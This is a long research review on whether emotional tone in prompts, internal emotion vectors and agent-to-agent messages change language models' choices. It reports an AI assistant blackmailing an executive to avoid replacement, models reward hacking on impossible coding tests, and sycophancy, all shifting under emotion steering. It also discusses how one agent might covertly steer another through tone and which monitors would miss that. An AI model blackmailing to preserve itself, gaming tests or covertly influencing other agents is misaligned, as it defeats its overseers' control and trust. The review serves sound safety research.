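Earlier work with the same kind of stories measured only what a model reports about itself. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), traumatic narratives raised GPT-4's reported anxiety, and mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its starting level. The supermarket experiment also measures the effect on shopping. It raises the concern that if a companion app discusses a user's trauma and also buys the user's food, the conversation could affect the shopping. Experiments with other tasks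 don't support the essay's broader claim that any emotional conversation could influence any later decision.

### A card game with feedback

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists designed to study how people learn from gains and losses. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 times from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money over time because of their large penalties. The other two pay only $50 a draw but make a profit over time. The score is the number of draws from the profitable decks minus the number from the losing ones.

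Before the game, each model wrote a scene to evoke a particular emotion without naming it. The scene stayed in the conversation while the model played. Ho and colleagues checked that the models' own ratings of their scenes separated the emotions by valence and arousal. They then tested four open-weight models in three agent designs, which differed in how they handled reasoning and the memory of earlier rounds.

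On average, emotion had no significant effect on the score, and most of the separate comparisons showed no significant difference either. There were 18 games in each condition, which is too few to detect small effects reliably but probably enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the supermarket.

Anger did change how some agents played. One design simply showed the model a list of past results before each draw. In this design, angry agents based on two Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds, by about 0.85 standard deviations. Anger also made the Qwen2.5-7B agent settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier. GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, instead settled later when angry.

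In another design, where the agent wrote itself notes about its strategy, anger made GPT-oss-20b slower to recover from a bad start. If it had mostly chosen losing decks in the first 20 rounds, it improved less over the next 20 than a calm agent did. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern weakly, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't show it. Ho and colleagues interpret this as reduced sensitivity to penalties. They looked for these effects after finding no general pattern and compared many combinations of model and design, so the individual results need replication.

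The agents were still trying to make money, so the emotional text does not seem to have given them a new goal. The changes in their early play also did not reliably raise or lower their scores. A sender would need to know the receiving agent's model and design, because the same angry text could make one agent commit early and another keep exploring.

### Choosing between a sure payment and a gamble

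Much stronger effects appear in Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues' *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which used prompts that told a model to simulate a feeling. In one task, the model chose between a sure payment S and a gamble that paid G with probability p. The difference in expected value is

ΔEV = pG − S

For a sure $5 against a 10% chance of $100, ΔEV is 0.1 × 100 − 5, or $5, so a player trying to maximise its average winnings would gamble. Tak and colleagues fitted the model's choices to the curve

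P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔEV + b))

where b is a general inclination to gamble and τ measures how closely the choices follow expected value. When b is zero, the model gambles half the time at ΔEV = 0. A positive b makes it gamble more at every value, and a larger τ makes the switch from refusing to gambling more abrupt.

With no emotion added, a reasoning model from the Qwen3 family switched sharply from declining bets to taking them at about ΔEV = 0. When the prompt asked for fear, it almost never gambled, however favourable the odds in the tested range. When the prompt asked for anger, it gambled more, even on bets with a negative ΔEV. Psychologists find shifts in the same directions in frightened and angry people, but the model's shifts are often far more extreme. For example, even mild fear stopped it from gambling altogether.

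Fear also had an effect in a second task, where the model could accept or reject bets with an equal chance of winning one amount and losing another. When told to act afraid, the model rejected them all. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a goal, because an agent can try to avoid risk in different settings. But both tasks were gambles, and each prompt included the instruction to act afraid, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would keep avoiding risk once that instruction was removed.

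The prompt's emotional tone probably did not cause the effect either. In the paper's illustration of the model's reasoning, the model recognises that gambling has the higher expected value, but declines because the user wants it to show fear. This is closer to following an instruction than to being influenced by tone, and a monitor that checked what the prompt asked for could find the instruction. Tak and colleagues also manipulated emotion by changing the model's internal activity directly, which produced more gradual shifts.

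Other tasks gave mixed results. The model rejected more unfair offers when prompted with sadness or disgust, and chose harsher punishments when prompted with anger. Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much it relied on stereotypes, and emotional prompts had no consistent effect on how much welfare assistance it awarded. Sadness made it slightly more cautious about bets with unknown odds, although sadness tends to make people less cautious.

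### Why the results differ

The large effects come from experiments in which the added text also introduced new content. The shopping agents read about violent events, and Tak and colleagues told their model what to feel. When experimenters kept the question the same and changed only a phrase or sentence around it, the effects were small. This is a problem for the hypothesis that tone alone can influence an agent, because adding a war story or an instruction to be afraid changes a message's stated content as well as its tone.

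The tasks also differ, however, which confounds the comparison. Most of the experiments that changed only the tone used questions with right answers. A shopping agent with a budget and no other instructions has many acceptable baskets, so a slight preference can change the outcome without making the agent fail at its task. Tone might therefore affect these choices more than the accuracy tests suggest. An experimenter could test this by giving shopping agents two reports of the same car crash, one written like an insurance form and the other in evident distress. The change would come from the emotional tone if only the distressed report made the baskets less healthy, and from the crash itself if both reports did.

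The strength of the passage may also matter, since a vivid story gives a model more emotional material than a single rude sentence. But strength can't explain everything, because the scenes in the card game were vivid enough for the models to tell the emotions apart and still had no average effect. Unlike the supermarket task, the card game also showed the agent how much it had won or lost after every draw, so whatever its initial mood, it could learn which decks paid.

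Differences between models explain some of the smaller results, such as the opposite effects of anger on GPT-oss-20b and the Qwen models. They are less likely to explain why the card game and the sure-payment task gave different results, since both studies included a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reasoning may partly explain that contrast. Tak and colleagues found that emotional prompts often changed little beyond style unless the model reasoned before answering, which gave it a chance to work out how a frightened person ought to choose. Reasoning also made the model's choices more consistent without an emotional prompt, so more capable reasoning doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore one.

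### Whether a sender could aim the effect

An agent that wanted to pass on a goal through tone would need to know which tone produces which outcome. In the supermarket experiment, all five traumatic stories made the baskets less healthy, so a sender could shift purchases in only one direction. It could predict that shift from research on stressed shoppers, but could not use it to make an agent prefer a particular brand or save money for next week. Fear and anger give more control in the sure-payment task, where one produces caution and the other risk-taking. But the sender could not easily produce moderate caution, because weaker wording did not reliably produce a weaker effect.

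*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* introduces EmotionRL, a system that learns to pick one of six emotional openings for each question. To train it, the researchers ran every training question with all six openings and recorded which ones led the model to the right answer. For each new question, the system chose the opening that seemed most likely to help. On all five sets of questions, it did at least about as well as the average for the six emotions when each was used for every question, and often modestly better.

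A model's responses to emotion therefore follow some usable pattern, but finding it took repeated access to the model and a known right answer for each training question. A sender with a hidden goal would have to run similar trials on the receiver, or on a copy, and score them by whether the receiver did what the sender wanted. EmotionRL also optimized only for correct answers, and nobody has shown that the same method could make a model pursue an outcome its user had not asked for.

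Ordinary persuasion gives a sender much more precise control than emotional text does. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) introduced ABxLab, a system that alters web pages before an agent sees them. MIT Media Lab tested 17 shopping agents in more than 80,000 experiments and found that prices, ratings, product order and explicit nudges strongly affected what the agents bought, and had far more effect on them than on people. A sender could use a nudge to promote a particular product, but a monitor reading the page could see the nudge.

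The agents in those tests treated a user's stated preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as fixed rules. The shopping agents in the trauma experiment had a budget but apparently no instruction to buy healthy food, and the healthiness of their baskets changed. Emotional text may most influence choices that the instructions leave open. A simple test would be to tell the agent to buy healthy food, which should shrink the effect if this explanation is right.

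## Experiments that change emotion representations inside a model

Emotional text usually adds new content to a prompt. Steering avoids this because researchers leave the prompt unchanged and add a chosen direction to the model's internal activity as it runs. They call the direction an emotion vector if it corresponds to an emotion concept such as "calm" or "desperate".

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, traces the method to earlier work on sentiment. In a 2017 text-prediction model, one artificial neuron tracked sentiment and influenced the output. A 2023 study then found a single direction for sentiment in newer models.

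### Finding an emotion vector and adding it back

The most extensive study comes from Anthropic. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, 205,200 stories in total. In each story, a character felt the given emotion.

They then fed the stories back through the same model. As a model reads, each of its layers represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for one emotion. Much of this average has nothing to do with the emotion, because all the stories are short pieces of fiction. To remove what the stories had in common, the researchers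 subtracted the mean across emotions:

v = m(emotion) − m(all emotions)

The vector v could still respond to features of a text unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions that together explained half the variance in that activity, and removed the part of v that lay along them.

Suppose the activity consisted of only three numbers, and these averaged (4, 1, 3) for stories about desperation and (1, 1, 2) across all emotions. The difference is (3, 0, 1). If neutral conversations vary mainly in the third number, the last step sets that number to zero and leaves (3, 0, 0) as the "desperate" vector.

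To steer the model, researchers add the vector back while it reads or writes:

h′ = h + s × N × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activity at one token, N is the typical size of the activity at that layer, and s is the strength. Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ lets s alone set the size of the push. A negative s pushes the model away from the emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues checked that the vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varied. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

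The two main axes of variation among the 171 vectors resemble valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity). For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on the first axis correlated with valence at r = 0.81, and positions on the second with arousal at r = 0.66. Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model that had not been trained as an assistant, and found a correlation of 0.72 for valence. The arousal correlation was 0.67, but the axis appeared only in later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reported peak valence correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. The arousal correlation reached 0.45 with stories from one of the models but no more than 0.21 with stories from the other.

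Valence therefore seems to be a general feature of how language models represent emotion, while arousal depends more on the method. Neither replication tested steering, so neither shows that the vectors affect behaviour. Hollowell even found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's stored representations of words, before any layer had processed them.

### Effects on preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect choices by asking Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They turned its choices into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by their results against one another. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to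 score low (r = −0.74).

The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity previously chosen over another 50% of the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering. Across the 35 vectors they tested, a vector's original correlation with preferences predicted its steering effect (r = 0.85).

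This result suggests how tone might influence a choice between options. If a purchasing agent always wrote about Supplier B with hostility, and that hostility changed how the scheduling agent represented the supplier's name, the scheduling agent might rank Supplier B lower. The experiment didn't test either step. It also measured only the model's stated preferences, so it doesn't show that the model would work towards a preferred option in later tasks.

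### Blackmail, cheating and sycophancy

Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes an evaluation in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does. Steering the early version with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it with "calm" lowered it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) gives the resulting rates as 72% with "desperate" and zero with "calm".

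*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that steering with either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effects did not simply follow valence. Reducing the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant. Moderate anger also increased it, but under strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Anyone trying to produce a particular effect would need to control both the emotion and its strength.

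In these scenarios, the emails contained both the threat of replacement and the means of resisting it, and steering with the vector changed how often the model used those means. The vector did not provide a goal, and it might have no noticeable effect on an agent whose task offers no similar opportunity.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in reward hacking, where a model passes a task's tests without properly doing the task. The researchers gave Claude programming problems with impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution could. Activity along the "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt and peaked as the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the test data. The model cheated more often when steered with the "desperate" vector and less often when steered with the "calm" vector.

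When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more often and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Increasing "desperate" raised the cheating rate by the same amount, but in some cases the model's reasoning was composed and methodical, with no emotional wording. A monitor that looked for signs of distress in the text would have missed those cases, although one that read the code could have found the shortcut. Similarly, if a desperate agent writes calmly, the next agent has no desperate tone to pick up, and the emotion can spread only through what the first agent does or decides to report.

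Sofroniew and colleagues also report an effect on sycophancy. Williams notes that the "loving" vector increased it. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that suppressing positive emotions reduced it but made the model harsher.

### Neutral words after an emotional message

In one Anthropic test directly relevant to messages that look neutral, a user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words and asks what to do. At the word that differs, emotion-related activity differs most in the early layers. Over the identical text that follows, it barely differs in the early layers but still differs in the late ones. The "happy" vector stays slightly more active in the "good" version throughout the party description, and the gap becomes much larger just before the model replies.

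A sentence without emotional wording can therefore affect a model differently depending on what came before it. Suppose the purchasing agent complains about a terrible month with Supplier B, then sends a second message containing only delivery dates. The scheduling agent reads those dates with the complaint still in its context, so a monitor would need the same history to anticipate the effect. If the scheduling agent forwarded only the dates, the next agent would not see the complaint.

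The test does not isolate tone, because "hard" and "good" also state different facts about the marriage, and a model has to track that difference to give sensible advice. A stricter version would state the same facts in two different tones.

The emotion vectors do not seem to hold a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues describe them as local, meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words. The model can recover an earlier emotion by attending to earlier text, so an emotion, like the goals Sen Sharma and colleagues studied, may last only while its source stays in the context.

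### Whether the model takes on the emotion it reads

Reading about fear might activate the "afraid" vector without making the model respond fearfully. To distinguish the emotion a model reads from the one it expresses, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the reply. They measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again just before the model's reply. The two sets of measurements hardly correlated (r = 0.11), and the second predicted the emotion in the reply much better than the first (r = 0.87 versus 0.59).

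In all eight cases, the "loving" vector became more active just before the reply, whatever the user had expressed. A user who said that AI made them nervous got a sympathetic answer rather than a nervous one. An anxious message from the purchasing agent might likewise make the scheduling agent reassuring. But these conversations were between a human user and an assistant, and models may respond differently to another agent working on the same task. Williams adds that the model has separate sets of directions for the speaker's emotions and the other person's.

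In the blackmail scenario, an emotion may have passed from a text to the model. The "desperate" vector was active while Claude read the executive's emails begging a colleague to keep the affair quiet, and again while Claude reasoned about its own situation. But Claude had only seven minutes before its replacement, which alone could explain the later activity. An experimenter could test this by rewriting the executive's emails in a calm tone and running the scenario again.

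### Smaller models

Jeong looked for vectors for 20 emotions in small open-weight models and steered nine of the models, which had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Jeong tried two ways of extracting the vectors. In one, the model wrote an emotional story and Jeong recorded its activity halfway through. In the other, the model only read a prepared passage. Writing separated the emotions better in all seven models where Jeong could compare the methods. But even the vectors for opposites such as "happy" and "sad" pointed in partly similar directions, possibly because activity in small models tends to lie in similar directions whatever they read.

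All nine models responded to steering in the expected direction. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended shift in 37 of 40 pairs of outputs. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Jeong steered an aggressive text towards calm. When the steering strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, the classifier's probability of anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041.

Under stronger steering, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 still wrote coherently at a strength of 0.05, while Gemma 3 repeated words and Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 produced nonsense. Some of the Qwen output switched to Chinese words related to the emotion, such as the word for "invade" when the emotion was "hostile". These experiments show that the vectors can change the emotional tone of a small model's writing, but did not test whether they change its decisions. Jeong acknowledges that the significance tests covered only one model and that the evidence for language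 switching came from one model family.

A follow-up paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), compared twelve models from six families. The relationships between emotion vectors were similar across five of the families, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. A Qwen and a Llama model that differed sharply on a test of compliance still had a correlation of 0.81. Two agents built on different models may therefore organise emotions similarly but respond to them differently. Comparisons with other studies are hard because changing only the method used to extract the vectors could reduce the similarity to 0.03 or less.

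Any large change to a model's internal activity can disturb it, so some apparent effects of emotion vectors may have little to do with emotion. To check for this, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared emotion vectors with random directions in two small Qwen models that labelled texts as positive or negative. Removing the emotion-related part of the activity lowered the two models' accuracy on tweets by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing a random part of matched size. On film reviews the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

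In steering tests by Khan and colleagues, a direction for valence had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions until they removed the components common in neutral text. They conclude that their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. Labelling sentiment is a much narrower task than deciding whether to blackmail someone, so the results don't refute Anthropic's findings, but they show why steering studies need random directions as controls.

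### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that abstract representations of emotion concepts lead it to express itself and behave like a person influenced by an emotion. They do not claim that it feels anything, and they warn that the mechanisms may be very different from those in people.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object that the term covers too little of what emotions do. In their account, emotions help a person interpret a situation and then reorganise how the person deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They accept that Claude picks up the emotional significance of a situation flexibly, but they see no sign that it reorganises its processing. They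 think Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts rather than emotions.

Goldenberg and Gross argue, in part, that a model performs the same fixed sequence of computations whatever its emotional representations contain. This seems hasty to me, because even though the sequence is fixed, how much each part of a text influences the next word depends on the model's internal activity. An emotion vector could therefore change what the model attends to, but Anthropic's preference and blackmail tests were not designed to find out whether it does. Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body or conscious feeling, and say that lasting changes in attention, processing speed and patterns of response would persuade them that a machine had emotions.

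*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that models have a "limited but genuine" form of functional emotional organisation, but distinguishes this from having an emotional character.

A pleasant state normally motivates whoever is in it to seek more of whatever caused it, and an unpleasant state motivates them to seek less. Williams finds little evidence that Claude's emotion vectors work this way. Anthropic steered with particular emotions but never along the general axis of valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. The vectors might instead represent preferences, judgements of value or the emotions of a character the model is playing.

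Williams also discusses a study by Han and colleagues that comes closer to connecting emotion with goals. They trained a small Qwen model to find rewards in a text-based maze and identified a direction in its activity that tracked success, both in the maze and on mathematics questions. Steering the model towards failure made it backtrack and refuse more often and express less confidence. The direction seems to represent how well the model is doing at its current task, so steering along it may change how the model pursues a goal without changing the goal itself.

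### From steering to a message

In steering, the experimenter changes the model's internal activity directly and chooses the strength of the change. In Anthropic's preference experiment, the change was half the typical size of the model's activity at each steered layer. A message from another agent would have to produce a similar change through its words alone.

The gambling experiments by Tak and colleagues suggest that prompting a model with an emotion and steering its internal activity towards that emotion can have different effects. When the prompt told their model to act afraid, it followed the instruction in a neutral voice. When they steered the same model towards fear, its reasoning sounded frightened, but its choices still depended on the odds. Steering towards sadness made the model less cautious about bets with unknown odds, whereas the sadness prompt had made it more cautious.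 The effects of steering were also smaller and less reliable. A worried message from another agent may not have either effect, because it doesn't tell the model to act afraid or directly change its internal activity.

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) also used steering, changing valence, arousal and a sense of control in a multi-step agent as it planned, made decisions and carried them out. They report that emotional biases accumulated along the chain of decisions and affected the outcome. But the steering acts inside the model as it runs, so the build-up may come from repeated steering rather than from a mood that passed from one step to the next. An experimenter could test this by steering only the first step and checking whether later steps still changed.

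Researchers could test the effect of a message's tone by giving an agent anxious and calm versions of the same message and measuring its emotion vectors as it read and acted. If its behaviour differed, they could repeat the anxious run with the extra activity along the "anxious" vector removed. If the agent then behaved as it had after the calm message, the tone probably worked through that vector. If the difference remained, the agent may instead have inferred something from the sender's anxiety, such as a risk that the message did not mention.

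## How mood spreads among agents in simulations and on a live network

The experiments described so far changed the mood of one model at a time. For a mood to spread through a group, other agents must perceive some sign of it and be changed by it. The most detailed study of this process is Funda Durupinar's *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, which simulates people moving through places such as a concert or a building being evacuated. A language model, usually Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plays each person.

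### Panic in a simulated crowd

About every three seconds, the software gives each agent a written summary of what it can perceive. An agent can see others up to 8 metres away and hear a scream from 20 metres. The summary gives the number of fearful faces, people fleeing and so on, and describes the nearest few people in detail. The model also receives the agent's personality, goal, situation, current mood and six most recent memories. It appraises the scene as that agent would and returns a target valence and arousal, each between −1 and 1. It also chooses the facial expression, gesture, sound and movement that other agents will perceive.

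The agent's mood then moves halfway to the target:

new mood = 0.5 × old mood + 0.5 × target

An agent with a valence of 0.1 and a target of −0.7 drops to −0.3, then to −0.5 if the next target is also −0.7. No rule copies a mood from one agent to another, so any spread depends on how the model appraises what it perceives.

To see how alarm travels, Durupinar placed 26 agents along an 80-metre lane, with a panicking cluster of four at one end. An agent counted as panicking if its valence was below zero and its arousal above 0.35. Over 30 runs, panic moved outwards as a front at about one metre per second. Within 12 metres of the cluster, 97% of agents panicked at some point, compared with 69% in the next 12 metres and 15% in the farthest part of the lane.

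In another test, 24 agents left a building and gathered in a safe area. Alarm started with one agent, and the share in panic rose from 5% to a peak of 47% within 20 seconds. It then settled at an average of 22%, although some runs ended with no panic and one with 76%. A simple epidemic model predicts such a plateau when people can catch a disease again after recovering. If I is the share of agents in panic, β the rate at which panic passes between them and γ the rate of recovery, then

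dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

New cases and recoveries balance when I = 1 − γ/β. The median ratio of β to γ was 1.4, which gives a plateau of about 29%. The match is rough, and no single pair of rates reproduced both the peak and the plateau. But the comparison helps explain why panic lasted even in a safe place. An agent that had calmed down could see a frightened neighbour and panic again.

Calm agents did little to reduce panic. Durupinar replaced four members of an evacuating crowd with calm, sociable agents that called out reassurance at every opportunity. Among the other agents, the share of appraisals in the panic range fell only from 77% to 69%. Outward signs of alarm fell further, from 46% to 31%, so anyone judging the crowd by its behaviour would have underestimated how much panic remained.

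The agents did respond to one another. When Durupinar hid all expressions in the lane, panic fell from 60% of appraisals to 9%. But they may have been passing on a belief about danger rather than a mood. When agents could see only gestures, those that saw someone shielding themselves or pointing in alarm were in panic 80% of the time. When they could see only faces, those that saw a fearful one were in panic 60% of the time. In their written reasoning, agents tended to treat the gestures as evidence of a threat and the faces as someone else's feelings.

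Agents also did not always take on the emotion they saw. In one scenario, four angry provocateurs joined a crowd trying to get through a narrow gate. When Durupinar gave the crowd disagreeable personalities, 54% of its appraisals showed signs of anger. In a crowd with average personalities, only 14% did, while 45% showed signs of fear.

The choice of model mattered even more. With GPT-4o mini in place of Gemini, no agent outside the original cluster panicked in any of 20 runs. The four agents that were supposed to start the panic showed alarm in only 3% of their appraisals, compared with 98% under Gemini. The other agents had almost nothing to react to, so the test can't show whether panic would have spread to them if it had started.

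The design makes contagion likely because the model is instructed to play a person in a crowd and update that person's feelings, and the summary labels faces as fearful. Durupinar acknowledges that this builds in some influence between agents. A scheduling agent has no instruction to have feelings, and nobody labels other agents' moods for it.

### Opposite moods in one conversation

Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Too Excited*, removed the labels by having agents built on small open-weight models talk to each other. They told one agent in each pair that it felt very pleasant and the other very unpleasant, both with high arousal. A separate model scored the mood of each message over 20 rounds.

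By the last round, the gap between the two agents' valence had shrunk from 2.0 to 0.2 for Llama 3 and from 2.2 to 0.2 for Gemma 2, even though each agent still had its original instructions. For Mistral, the gap shrank only from 1.9 to 1.4. With Llama 3.2, the unhappy agent's valence quickly moved towards the happy one's.

This looks like contagion, but the models' default tone could also explain it. In an earlier test, where the models answered a neutral script, they tended to write more positively and less intensely than instructed. An unhappy agent might therefore have become more cheerful regardless of what its partner wrote. Pairing two unhappy agents would help separate the explanations, since neither would have a cheerful partner to influence it.

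### Passing a text down a chain

Transmission chains measure this kind of drift directly. The first participant reads a text and retells it, the second receives only that retelling and retells it in turn, and so on. Psychologists have used the method since the 1930s to study how stories change as people pass them on.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. They started from 20 human-written texts and told the models to rephrase each text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At every step they measured toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity on a scale from −1 to 1, difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader would need) and length.

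To find out whether texts moved towards a typical value, they fitted a line for each model, task and property:

final value = a + s × initial value

When s is between 0 and 1, running the chain repeatedly brings every text closer to a / (1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and measure its strength as 1 − s. For example, if a is 0.4 and s is 0.2 for positivity, the attractor is 0.5. After one run, a gloomy text that starts at −0.5 will end at about 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 will end at about 0.58. The gap between them shrinks from 1.4 to 0.28, a fifth of its original size.

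Toxicity fell almost to zero within a few steps. Positivity lasted better, and its distribution changed less when the models only rephrased the text than when they continued it or took inspiration from it. In general, the attractors were stronger when the task gave the models more freedom. An agent that rephrases a colleague's message and forwards it would therefore probably preserve more of the tone than one that uses the message as material for a new report.

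The models also drifted towards different values, and Llama 3 8B settled at a lower positivity than most of the others. Results from a single reply didn't always predict results from a chain. In the inspiration task, Mistral's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but more toxic after nine.

### What survives a hundred handoffs

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested something closer to a handoff between working agents. They had copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash pass a message along a chain of 100 relays, telling each copy to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran 100 chains for each text. One experiment used five social media posts about leaving a job, taking a new one and moving to another city. The posts gave the same facts, but their emotion ranged from none to capital letters and tears. Another language model rated the intensity of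 each post from 1 to 7.

| Original post | Intensity at the start | Intensity after 100 relays |
|---|---|---|
| Purely factual | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Mild | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Moderate | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| Strong | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Extreme | 6.75 | 3.65 |

All five posts became less intense, but by different amounts. The strong post ended up less intense than the mild one, so the last agent in the chain could not reliably tell which had started out more emotional.

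The kind of emotion lasted much longer than its intensity. In a second experiment, each post expressed anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope, and the rating model chose which of the five fitted best. After 100 relays, it still recognised anxiety in 96% of chains, anger in 94% and joy in 89%. If loss were equally likely at every relay, anxiety would be lost at a rate of about 0.04% per relay, far below the 10% misreading rate in the earlier worked example. Hope survived in only 32% of chains and mostly turned into joy, while disgust survived in 4% and mostly turned into hope.

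These results do not show that tone survived independently of content. The angry post described a betrayal and a forced departure, and the anxious one described a fear of failure and physical symptoms of worry. A short, flat summary could keep these details as facts, and the rating model would still label it angry or anxious. A monitor that read for content could find the same details.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also had the model rewrite the final text for a human reader. This step changed the negative emotions more than the 100 relays before it. The share of anxious posts that still came across as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and more than half came across as hopeful. For anger, the share fell from 94% to 59%. A supervisor who read only the final report would often miss anxiety that the agents had been passing along.

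### Why drift erases a signal

Tone can carry information down a chain only if messages that start out sounding different still sound different at the end. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this more cleanly in another experiment, though they varied certainty rather than emotion. They wrote ten versions of the same facts about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely sure, and scored them from 0 to 10 for assertiveness. After 100 relays, all ten averaged about 4.4. The gap between the five more hesitant versions and the five more assertive ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25.

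That last quarter of a point was about 0.45 standard deviations of the final scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a reader who saw one final text and guessed which group it came from would be right about 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. Knowing the model's usual tone would not help much, because subtracting it from the scores would leave the two groups overlapping just as much.

Shorter chains lose less emotion, but emotional intensity fell fastest in the first ten relays, by which point disgust was recognisable in only 16% of chains. Mixing models may increase the loss. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that repeated translation distorted facts more when the chain included more languages or models, but it did not measure tone.

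A team can avoid much of this loss by keeping the original messages. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traced most of the loss of task knowledge in chains of agents to summaries of earlier summaries, and found that writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. This might also preserve tone, because every agent would work from the first message instead of a summary with a flatter tone. The tone would then reach each agent in a single relay, though, rather than through a chain.

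### Conversations that turn blissful

A model's usual tone in open-ended conversation can be very expressive. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes Anthropic's observation that two copies of Claude 4, given little instruction except to talk to each other, tended to drift into talk of consciousness and spirituality. This pattern became known as the "spiritual bliss attractor".

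Other models do this too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort conversations into six phases, ending with spiritual or meditative convergence and "symbolic compression". Conversations between copies of Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the last two phases before the halfway point and stayed there. Conversations between copies of Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano or Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach them.

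*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scored the emotions in early and late messages and found a milder version of the pattern. Admiration scores rose from 0.059 to 0.213 for a Gemini Flash Lite model and from 0.026 to 0.136 for Qwen 3.5, but fell slightly for Grok 4.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron.

Two copies of a model could become blissful together because each picks up the other's mood and intensifies it, or because each drifts that way independently, since they have the same training and tendencies. Some evidence suggests that a partner isn't essential. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience*, single models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families began to describe experiences of their own when researchers told them to keep attending to their own processing. But those were claims about consciousness rather than bliss. A better comparison would pair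 a model that usually reaches the blissful phases with one that doesn't, and see which changed.

### Hostility on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in subject-based communities. People are only supposed to watch. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected about a million posts and three million comments by 148,000 agents from the site's first month.

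Feng and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-nano, label each text as positive, neutral or negative and choose its main emotion from a list of eight, or "neutral". The model also recorded whether the text contained conflict, which meant insulting or confrontational language aimed at someone else, not just disagreement. They checked the model's judgements of community norms against a known pattern in the data, but they don't report checking the emotion labels this way or having people review them.

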